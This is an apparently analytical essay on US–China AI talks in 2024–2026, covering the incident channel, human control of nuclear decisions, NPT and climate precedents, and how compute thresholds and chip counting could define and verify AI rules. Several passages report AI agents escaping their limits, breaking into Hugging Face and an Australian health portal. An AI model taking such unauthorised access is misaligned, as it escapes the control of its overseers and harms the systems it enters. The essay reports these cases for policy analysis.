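Biden and Xi met again in Lima on 16 November 2024, and both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government could use AI to interpret radar signals, rank threats and recommend a response, and still comply as long as a person made the decision. The text is therefore much narrower than an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which is how the Los Angeles Times describes it.

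Sullivan says that he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but that the team didn't seem particularly interested. The two governments held no further formal talks on AI risks until 2026.

### Two summits and two texts

According to the Los Angeles Times, the Trump administration changed its mind because of Mythos, an Anthropic model whose ability to break into computer systems alarmed both governments. Shortly before Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, a senior official said the White House wanted a channel of communication on AI but had not yet decided how formal it should be.

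After the summit, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the first account of what the leaders had agreed. According to Semafor, he said the two governments would hold talks to find best practices for keeping AI models away from non-state actors. On 19 May a Chinese spokesman confirmed that the governments would hold a dialogue on AI and said they should work together on developing and governing it, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's report of his remarks doesn't mention non-state actors.

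On 20 September Bessent met He Lifeng, China's chief economic negotiator, in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent didn't explain how it would work, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

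Xi came to Washington a few days later, and each government published its own list of results. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs released *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which lists AI seventh of eight.

The two texts agree in substance. Both describe a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and say the two countries agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The American text, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), says the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while the Chinese text says "in November 2026". The White House also says the two countries "established" the dialogue, while Beijing says they agreed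 to establish it.

The most visible difference is in what the two sides call the technology. The American fact sheet uses "super intelligence", or SI, throughout, and the White House said the two leaders had agreed on the term. The Chinese text uses "AI". When reporters asked about this, China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but did not adopt the term.

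Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean systems far more capable than people at nearly everything. If the American text used the word that way, the channel would cover only systems that may not exist yet. American officials clearly use it as a synonym for AI. This loose usage does little harm in a fact sheet, but a binding agreement would need a single definition.

China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, also went beyond the published list, saying that the two leaders had agreed to work together through the dialogue to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Trump put more emphasis on what he had not agreed to. He told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up its AI work to China while the United States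 was leading (quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Earlier that week he had told the UN General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI", according to The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026).

### What Bessent said in November

Bessent described a fuller agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgment "firmly in command". He also said they were setting up a direct channel for either to promptly warn the other of a serious incident, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sputnik, a Russian state agency, reported this as the launch of the dialogue, although Bessent had said in September that it was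 already established.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to the Chinese account, published in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The account does not say whether Trump agreed.

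The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had reached an understanding about war. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing it in two ways. In one, humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the other, the two countries would not start a "major military operation" unless a person was involved.

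The two versions are very different. Warships in both navies carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a person may be too slow. Taken literally, the first version would prohibit firing them automatically. The second would change almost nothing, since neither country is known to be planning to let a computer start a major operation. It would also let an autonomous drone choose its own targets once a commander had launched the operation. A person could also be "involved" without being in control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

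VOA also notes that no written statement after the talks included the understanding. Bessent's account may still be accurate. Beijing confirmed his description of the May agreement within days, at least in outline, and a rule about human involvement would fit Xi's public remarks. But the White House had also presented the term "super intelligence" as agreed, and China didn't adopt it. Until Beijing publishes something, it is unclear which of Bessent's versions Beijing accepted, or whether Xi thought he was accepting a rule at all.

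Trump announced a second unwritten result on 20 November. He said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", but gave no details or timetable, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). This was a change of tone, as Trump had recently been rejecting controls on AI. The commitment is about as vague as his promise with Xi and Vladimir Putin to discuss nuclear risks.

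### The channel in December 2026

It isn't clear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. The Korea Times had read the September fact sheet as pointing to the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen, where they did discuss AI. If that meeting counts, both governments kept to the schedule. Neither appears to have announced a separate session of officials or experts on AI. China's commerce ministry did announce that the new Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

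The channel was still not operating in mid-November, and neither government appears to have announced its opening since. The published texts don't specify which office would answer on either side, whereas the 1987 US–Soviet agreement on risk reduction centres provided for a centre in each capital. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulators. So far Bessent and He, both economic officials, have done the public work.

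The governments have not published a definition of an incident either. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report and what each side would have to disclose. Experts who spoke to VOA suggested several thresholds. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and said that anything affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

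The choice of threshold would have mattered in July 2026, when nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Triolo's wording would cover the incident even if the damage stayed inside the United States, while Chan's would probably exclude it. The American proposal on threats to national security might or might not cover it, depending on who was deciding.

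That attack also shows why Triolo thinks each government first needs a domestic rule requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. OpenAI says it discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. Until then, the US government could hardly have told Beijing whose agents they were. A company that must report an incident to its own government may not want the details to reach a foreign rival, because they could reveal how its model works or how to attack it. Triolo says how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects such information.

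### Why analysts call it confidence-building

Like the Cold War hotlines, the September texts impose no limits, so each country may still train any model, release it and give it to its army. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel there that the dialogue could help the two governments understand AI's risks and serve as a confidence-building measure. He also thought the September results might be close to the most the relationship would allow, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up (VOA).

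MacCarthy and Schonander think the talks should stick to exchanging technical practices on a few shared dangers, such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems, and leave out export controls and open-source policy. This would avoid the problem in Geneva, where the Chinese side wanted to discuss little except export controls. But it would also leave out the questions on which the two governments would have to give something up, so a successful exchange would be weak evidence that they could agree on a limit.

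The United States and China can both look responsible by holding talks on AI without slowing down. Some critics think the talks mainly suit China. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist quoted in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), says Beijing's goal was to keep dragging things out. Delay seems to suit Trump at least as well. He says America is ahead and should stay there, and his administration tightened its chip controls on the day he met Xi in Shenzhen.

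The Lima statement is different because it says governments should not let a machine decide to use nuclear weapons. That makes it a norm in the sense used for the NPT, though it required little of either country, since neither was known to be planning this and neither can check the other's compliance.

### The pledge on commercial hacking

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of intellectual property by computer to help its own companies. The pledge did not cover ordinary spying, so it would not have forbidden a recent hack that stole the personal records of more than 20 million people from the US government's personnel office.

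The United States had pressured China with threats before the summit. In 2014 it charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and in the weeks before the summit U.S. officials made it known that they were preparing sanctions. A senior Chinese official flew to Washington to settle the terms. The two governments also agreed to hold regular ministerial talks on cybercrime and to set up a hotline for problems that arose between meetings.

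The rule spread quickly. Britain and China made a similar pledge in October. In mid-November, less than two months after the Washington summit, the leaders of the G20 (a group of large economies that includes China, Russia and India) declared that no country should engage in this kind of theft. They used almost the same words as Obama and Xi, including the phrase "providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". Australia and Canada later made their own agreements with China.

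This is the best example of a US–China text leading to a wider norm. The G20 rule copied its wording, and China could have blocked the rule because the G20 works by consensus. But the G20 declaration wasn't binding, and most of the other leaders could accept it without giving up anything their governments admitted to doing.

Compliance is harder to judge. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that break-ins by groups based in China had fallen sharply, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, a year before the pledge. The American charges, Xi's reorganisation of the army and his campaign against corruption may all have contributed. In 2018 American officials accused China of breaking the pledge and charged two men they said were working with its Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusation.

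The pledge had no inspectors and no agreed way to prove that a government "knowingly" supported a theft. The same problem has come up with AI. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models using the models' outputs, a technique called distillation. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of this, according to The Straits Times. Beijing called the charge groundless. Even if the two governments agreed on the facts, they could argue about whether distillation is theft and whether awareness amounts to support.

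Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami. The G20 has adopted a US–China rule before and could do so again, but the September texts give the two countries only a way to communicate, not a rule to bring to the summit.

### The climate announcement

On 12 November 2014 Obama and Xi announced their countries' climate targets. The United States would cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025. China intended its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030, and about a fifth of its energy to come from sources other than fossil fuels by then. Thirteen months later nearly 200 governments adopted the Paris Agreement.

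The two countries produced more than a third of the world's greenhouse gases, so their announcement made a global deal look worth joining. Developing countries had long held that rich ones should carry most of the burden. The announcement kept that principle but added that responsibilities should be seen "in light of different national circumstances", which let the division shift as countries grew richer. Negotiators used the phrase at UN talks in Lima a month later, and it went into the Paris Agreement.

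But the United States and China didn't settle the core of the Paris Agreement between themselves. In 2011, all the parties to the UN climate convention decided to negotiate a deal for everyone by 2015, and in 2013 they asked each government to propose its own contribution. The European Union announced its target a few weeks before Obama and Xi announced theirs. The negotiations included all the parties from the start, and the bilateral push probably made them more likely to succeed.

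At the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, the United States and China worked out a text with India, Brazil and South Africa in a small meeting near the end. Several governments objected that they had been left out, and the conference only "took note" of the text. In 2014, by contrast, the two powers announced limits on their own emissions and left the treaty to the full conference, which gave other governments less to resent.

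They had also helped with a narrower climate problem in June 2013, when Obama and Xi agreed to use the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, to reduce hydrofluorocarbons. These gases are used in refrigerators and air conditioners and warm the climate strongly. As with the NPT, small states proposed the idea and a large one had to drop its opposition. Micronesia and Mauritius had made the proposal in 2009, and China had been among the countries resisting it. The protocol's members adopted the change in 2016.

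The Paris Agreement has survived the departure of the United States, one of its founders, which left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. China and nearly all the other members stayed, but the agreement no longer covers a large part of the emissions it was meant to reduce.

### Where the nuclear statement came from

The Lima statement on nuclear weapons followed an earlier one by the United States, Britain and France. In a paper for the 2022 NPT review conference, the three countries promised to maintain "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024 an American official publicly asked China and Russia to make a similar promise.

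The newsletter AI Safety in China credits the Geneva talks with producing the Lima statement. The talks may have helped, but the substance of the statement already existed, and Washington was asking for it before the delegations met. Three allies set a standard and China accepted part of it two years later, which is closer to a club-first order than a bilateral-first one.

China accepted only part of the 2022 promise, which covers both a decision and the actions that inform it, such as assessing whether an attack is under way. The Lima statement covers only the decision. In September 2024, two months before Lima, about sixty governments at a conference in Seoul endorsed a document on military AI with a nuclear passage close to the 2022 version, but China did not. Perhaps Beijing found a short sentence agreed with Washington easier to accept than a text from a conference it didn't control.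 But the Seoul document covered many other subjects, so its nuclear passage may not have been the obstacle.

Russia doesn't appear to have made the same promise, even in the Shenzhen declaration, where the other two governments had already accepted the sentence.

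## Does AI have two leaders with a shared interest?

### The argument in five premises

So far neither the United States nor China has had to give up anything it wanted in order to agree on AI. People who expect more from them often point to the 1960s, when two rivals settled a rule and most other countries accepted it. To carry that history over to AI, they need five premises:

1. Two states hold most of the capability.
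2. Those two states share an interest that outweighs their rivalry.
3. Governments can define what they want to forbid and check that nobody is doing it.
4. The two states can bring others along.
5. There is enough time to do this before the technology spreads or causes a disaster.

The best-known version of this argument is *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), by former US secretary of state Henry A. Kissinger and political scientist Graham Allison. They call the United States and the Soviet Union "duopolists" that both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from states that could threaten them. They argue that only the United States and China have the talent, research institutes and computing power to train the most sophisticated AI models, so the two have a short opportunity to set limits. They wanted Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to talk privately first. Formal negotiations among countries with advanced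 AI programmes would follow, as would an agency like the IAEA.

That sequence is looser than the one behind the NPT, because the two powers would talk first but would not agree on a text before others joined. Kissinger and Allison also acknowledge problems with the third and fifth premises, since AI is harder to count than missiles and is developing too fast for long negotiations, but they say almost nothing about the fourth.

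Others have since made parts of the same case. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the lawyer Peter Salib propose that both governments back a single laboratory, which would require far more trust than a treaty. Biden's former adviser Jake Sullivan argues in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that neither country can safely race ahead without engaging the other on the dangers. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), published by GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, relies on the precedent of rivals who contained nuclear and cyber threats.

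Bill Bishop's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, published in September 2026, is the closest match to the NPT sequence. It recommends narrow understandings between the two governments and then "eventual multilateralization of successful norms". Bishop, who writes a newsletter on China, drafted the proposal with an AI model called Astra and doubts that the politics will allow it.

### How much the two countries hold

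The United States had an estimated 31,000 nuclear warheads in 1967, its peak, and the Soviet Union had about 8,000. Britain, France and China had a few hundred between them. No measure of AI capability is as simple as a count of warheads, but several allow a rough comparison.

| Measure | Leading country | Second country | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads, 1967 | United States, nearly 80% | Soviet Union, about 20% | About 1% |
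| AI computing power acquired since 2022 | United States, 72% | China, about 10% | About 18% |
| Performance of large AI computing clusters, May 2025 | United States, about 75% | China, 15% | About 10% |
| Notable AI models released in 2025 | United States, 50 | China, 30 | South Korea next, with 5 |

The first computing figure comes from *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, and the second comes from an earlier Epoch AI survey. Caixin Global (2026) reports the American and Chinese model counts from Stanford University's AI Index, and BestHub's *2026 AI Index* gives South Korea's count.

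The United States has roughly seven times as much computing power as China, a larger lead than the roughly four-to-one lead it had over the Soviet Union in warheads. The rest of the world also has a much larger share of computing power than it had of nuclear weapons. But the figures for China are uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the data on Chinese systems as a lower bound because China's computing infrastructure is opaque. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips equivalent to about 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China, roughly a third of the country's computing power. The true number could be less than half or more than double that. Chinese companies also rent computers abroad.

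The hardware gap may still widen. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips.

The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller. According to Caixin Global, Stanford concluded that it had largely closed, and BestHub puts the American lead in March 2026 at 2.7%. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months (range four to fourteen) through 2025. These findings are compatible, because a small difference in scores can take months to close.

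*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, ranked third on an independent index a day later. Kimi K3 beat the strongest American model on only 12 of the 35 tests that its own developer published.

Developers elsewhere are further behind. In May 2025 the French company Mistral released a model that scored about 12 points below OpenAI's best on Epoch's index. At the end of that year the gap between the best American and Chinese models was about nine points. Poleg, using Epoch's data, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models. The first premise therefore holds for the frontier, but a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip (Stanford HAI, 2026), whereas in 1967 neither superpower depended on a third party to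 build its weapons.

### A lead of four months

Some developers publish their models' weights (trained parameters), so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the models. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The Chinese company Moonshot published Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. It scored slightly higher than GPT-5, the leading American model in August 2025.

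This makes the duopoly much less secure than the nuclear one. The Soviet Union needed four years, a crash programme and spies to copy the American bomb. A medium-sized company can now download a model nearly as capable as those that only a few laboratories had in the spring. A rule limiting a capability to two countries would have to take effect before anyone published a model with that capability, because nobody can recall the copies.

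The lag is an average over many kinds of task, so it may be longer or shorter for the abilities that governments worry about most. Large models also need expensive hardware. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is much too large for a home computer. And the four-month figure depends on companies continuing to publish their models. If Beijing told Moonshot and its competitors to stop, the lag would probably grow, because several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. China's agreement would therefore be valuable even if its share of the world's computing power stayed at a tenth.

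### Companies own most of it

In 1967 governments owned every nuclear warhead, so a government that signed a treaty could comply by limiting its own weapons. Companies own the leading AI models and most of the computing power. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. To keep a promise about the leading models, the United States would have to pass laws, write licence conditions or persuade several competing firms. The government might also know less than these companies about what their models can do.

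Companies also spread the technology for reasons unrelated to foreign policy. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading Chinese AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, and publishing model weights is one way for a poorer competitor to win users. The Soviet government could decide not to give Egypt a bomb, but in China companies have been deciding whether to release model weights, largely for business reasons.

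A commentary in Arab News rightly concludes that talks on AI must involve more people than nuclear talks did, because many American firms are competing with one another. But arms control has dealt with private industry before. Private firms built reactors in the 1960s, and West German industry's fear of industrial espionage was one reason Article III took so long to negotiate. Governments eventually brought those firms under safeguards through national law. The small number of leading AI companies also helps, since a handful of companies is easier to regulate than thousands.

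The harder problem may be that Beijing can pressure its companies more directly than Washington can. Americans could suspect China of secretly letting a company cheat, and the Chinese could suspect the United States of blaming violations on companies it claims it cannot control.

### Three kinds of shared interest

Two rivals can share an interest in avoiding accidents between them, keeping a dangerous technology from third parties, or restraining each other. The United States and the Soviet Union backed the NPT to keep nuclear weapons from third parties, and set up the hotline to avoid accidents.

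Official statements on AI best support a shared interest in avoiding accidents. Bessent said in November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that the Chinese government warned in 2021 that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation. The same article says that a false, AI-generated intelligence report nearly started a war between the two countries in the spring of 2026. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that cooperation may have better prospects where AI and nuclear weapons overlap than elsewhere in either field.

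The AI agents that escaped their intended limits in 2026 are further evidence that both countries are exposed. Besides the break-in at Hugging Face, Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. An agent that can get into an Australian system could presumably get into a Chinese one, and Chinese developers have no obvious protection against similar failures. But both incidents involved an American company's agents, so they are better evidence that China is exposed to American mistakes than that the United States is equally exposed to Chinese ones. Beijing could conclude that American companies should slow down while Chinese companies catch up.

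The second interest has some support, mostly from Washington and mostly about criminals and terrorists. Bessent's account of the planned talks in May was about non-state actors. The nearest Chinese equivalent is Wang Yi's remark about jointly preventing misuse.

The NPT, however, restricted other states, including some of the superpowers' allies. Washington and Beijing can easily agree that criminals should not have powerful AI, because criminals have no government to defend them. Neither has said that France, India or Saudi Arabia should go without it. The American government promotes exports of American AI to friendly countries, and Chinese companies give their models to anyone who wants them.

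*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes American export controls as the beginnings of a nonproliferation regime for chips, and proposes turning them into an agreement that would deny the most advanced chips to countries that didn't join. But the existing controls mainly target China. They look more like American policy in the 1940s, when the United States tried to buy up the world's uranium to keep it from the Soviet Union, than like the US-Soviet cooperation of 1967.

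Economic incentives also discourage the United States and China from colluding to limit the spread of AI. An ally with its own bomb needed its protector less, but a country that runs its hospitals and ministries on American or Chinese AI becomes more dependent on its supplier. Each power can therefore gain influence by supplying other countries, and would leave those customers to its rival if it held back.

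This could change, as it did with nuclear weapons in the 1960s. If a published model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, both governments would lose more from the model's spread than they would gain from new customers. Bishop's proposal lists biological catastrophe, fraud and unstable financial markets among the risks that would harm both countries wherever they started. An AI version of the NPT is more plausible for a few such abilities than for frontier AI in general.

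### Neither government wants to slow down

Official statements show almost no sign of the third interest, mutual restraint. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026). In July he had said that whoever won the AI race was "probably going to win, period", as quoted by GCSP. In May Bessent called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead, as Lawder reported for Reuters. In June he said the country's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office.

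China has been less blunt. Xi talks about keeping AI under human control, and his government doesn't seem to have explicitly rejected a slowdown. But War on the Rocks reports that China's current five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, and a government that wanted to slow down would be unlikely to set that goal.

Both countries also stayed out of a September declaration, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Union initially signed. It asked for mandatory testing, outside review and reporting of serious incidents. Those demands fall well short of a slowdown, so their absence suggests that the two countries don't want others to set even modest rules for them.

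### Would the side that is ahead bind itself?

If McGuire is right that China believes it can catch up, limits will be hard to agree on, because China won't accept a rule that keeps it in second place and the United States won't accept one that lets China draw level. Bessent, by contrast, told CNBC (2026) in May that the United States could hold talks because "we are in the lead". That is a good explanation of why Washington is willing to talk, but it doesn't imply that Washington would accept limits.

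**Illustration 4: two optimists.** Suppose winning the AI race is worth 10 to either country and losing is worth nothing. The United States thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, so it values racing at 8. China thinks it has a 50% chance, so it values racing at 5. These values add up to 13, so no division of a prize worth 10 would give both countries as much as they expect from racing.

Now suppose both believe that racing might cause a disaster worth −20 to each of them. If they put the chance at 5%, racing is still worth 7 to the United States and 4 to China, so they cannot make a deal. At 10%, it is worth 6 and 3, so both would prefer to stop racing and split the prize 6.5 to 3.5. A deal becomes possible once they put the risk above 7.5%.

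Both countries have to believe in the danger, though. If only China does, and puts the risk at 10%, the United States still values racing at 8 and China values it at 3, so the total is again more than 10. Trump has called the broader alarm about AI a "hoax", according to The Tribune. The illustration also assumes that an agreement would remove the danger and that each side could trust the other to comply.

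The available evidence gives both the United States and China reason to be optimistic about their position in AI. The United States has a seven-to-one lead in chips, which may grow. Chinese models are a few months behind American ones, despite years of American export controls.

The usual reply is that the United States and the Soviet Union reached several agreements while one of them was ahead. Kissinger and Allison point out that the two powers found shared interests while each was still trying to gain superiority. The hotline, the partial test ban and the central bargain of the NPT all came before the Soviet Union had caught up in long-range missiles. The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?* adds that in 1972 the two signed a treaty on missile defences and agreed to their first limits on strategic weapons while continuing to compete.

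The two powers made different kinds of agreements before and after they reached parity. Before parity, they agreed to talk in emergencies, to test only underground and, in the NPT, to keep nuclear weapons from other countries. When President Johnson proposed a freeze on strategic missiles and bombers in 1964, Moscow refused because the freeze would have kept it far behind. It accepted a freeze on missile launchers in 1972, after it had built enough of them. So the objection is right about mutual restraint, but the NPT is strong evidence that unequal rivals can agree about third parties.

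Even that counterexample depends on how safe the leader felt. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports Boudreaux and colleagues' argument that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) similarly dates the start of arms control to the instability that followed the years of American advantage.

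The United States became vulnerable to Soviet nuclear retaliation well before the Soviet Union matched its arsenal. According to Kissinger and Allison, US intelligence estimated in 1962 that Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans even after a successful American first strike. By 1967 the United States had four times as many warheads as the Soviet Union but still could not protect its cities.

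Nobody can give Trump or Xi a comparable estimate for AI. The people who fear a catastrophe disagree about how likely it is and what it would look like, so a president can dismiss the danger. Boudreaux and colleagues think a broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers share some idea of what "AI stability" would mean.

A lead in AI might also matter more than a lead in warheads. Extra warheads were of little use once the other side could retaliate. But if AI speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could keep growing, and a government that expected this would have a strong reason not to stop.

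## Could an AI rule be defined, checked and extended to others?

Even if the United States and China wanted a rule on AI, they would still have to define what it forbids. The NPT could ban an object, the nuclear explosive device, which no power station or hospital needs.

The Nonproliferation Treaty left "manufacture" undefined, but Arms Control Wonk (2008) cites the arms control scholar Josef Goldblat as finding that nobody had challenged William Foster's test of purpose. Iran could still enrich uranium to 60% and say that it was not manufacturing a weapon. But if a country builds and tests a bomb, seismographs around the world will detect the explosion, and nobody will need to argue about what "manufacture" means.

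AI has no comparable event. Negotiators could draw a line in at least four places, and each has a case that breaks it.

| Possible rule | Closest existing version | A case that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the computing used to train a model | EU and former US reporting thresholds | A small model trained on a large one's answers |
| Ban the release of models with a dangerous ability | Safety tests before release | A model that passes, then gains the ability when a user retrains it |
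| Ban a use, such as deciding to launch nuclear weapons | The 2024 Lima statement | An officer with three minutes to approve a computer's advice |
| Require governments to report incidents | The planned US–China channel | An incident caused by a government's own hacking |

### Four lines and what breaks them

Governments have mostly decided which models to regulate by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. An executive order by Joe Biden required companies to report on models above 10²⁶, until Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), these schemes depend on figures that companies report themselves, and no government has set up an independent technical way to check them.

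Distillation, which Washington accuses DeepSeek and Alibaba of using, gets around a compute limit. A company that trains a model on a stronger model's answers can stay below a threshold that the stronger model crossed. Better training methods have a similar effect. If a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations today and researchers halve that number every year, it will take about 6 × 10²⁴ after four years, which is also below the EU's threshold.

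Over time, a fixed threshold also covers models that nobody is worried about. Ansari reports that the computing used for leading models has doubled about every six months, and that some researchers already want the EU to raise its threshold to 10²⁶.

A rule about tested abilities would be closer to what people fear. Governments might agree, for example, that nobody may release a model that gives real help to someone making a biological weapon. But a test shows only what the testers got the model to do. If a developer publishes a model that passes, a user can retrain it on material the developer left out. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that new abilities can emerge unexpectedly and that performance does not follow predictably from training compute, so developers would also have trouble knowing in advance whether they were about to break the rule. The two governments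 would also have to share the test, but a good test of bioweapons knowledge contains questions that neither would want to give the other.

The Lima statement restricts how AI is used. An officer might have three minutes to approve a launch that a computer recommends, with no other way to find out whether missiles are coming. Both governments could call this compliance because a person made the decision. The understanding Scott Bessent described after Shenzhen is even looser. Neither government has explained which operations count as major or how anyone would monitor them, according to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be involved*.

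A duty to report incidents is easier to accept because it forbids nothing except failing to report them. But it would fail if, for example, an American intelligence agency's AI hacking agent got out of control in a Chinese hospital network, because the United States could not report the accident without admitting to the break-in. A government may also not find out about an incident in time, as with the attack on Hugging Face.

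Negotiators could combine two of these lines, using training compute to decide which models need testing and the test results to decide which ones developers may release. Developers could then still release large but harmless models. The rule would miss a small distilled model with a dangerous ability, though governments have used an imperfect definition of "manufacture" for more than fifty years.

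The NPT also had to define which countries could keep nuclear weapons, and it did so with a cutoff date. A similar cutoff for AI would have to refer to models, most of which belong to companies that can merge, relocate or be sold to foreign buyers.

### How inspectors count nuclear material

IAEA inspectors compare a plant's records of its nuclear material with what they measure on site, and rely on seals and cameras between visits.

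They also need to know how much missing material would matter. The agency uses a "significant quantity", which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that this is the approximate amount at which the agency can no longer exclude the possibility of a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. People often mistake it for the minimum needed to build one.

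Inspectors then have to discover a loss in time. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the agency bases its detection target on how long a state would need to turn diverted material into weapon parts, assuming the state has already built and tested everything else. The target is one month for one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium, as the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran when inspections there were overdue. The quantity and the target time determine how often inspectors visit.

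These figures are compromises. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kg for plutonium. Moore estimates that the IAEA, which is already short of money, would have to inspect about twice as often if it used that figure. Measurement errors also add up at big plants. A plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can account for it to within 1% has an uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

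Counting also requires access. In January 2026 the IAEA (2026) told Iran that it could not conclude that Iran had diverted no nuclear material without reports and inspections. Even so, the agency reports that it carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites in 2024, while no inspectorate does anything similar for AI.

### Counting chips

Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to uranium. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes Mauricio Baker's argument that governments could make AI about as checkable as nuclear weapons have been by focusing on hardware. The argument has some merit because chips can be counted, very few factories make them, and a large training run needs thousands of them for months.

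*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking AI chips, because a search for hidden data centres would probably miss some. An inspector could start with the factory's sales records and check that each chip is where its owner says it is.

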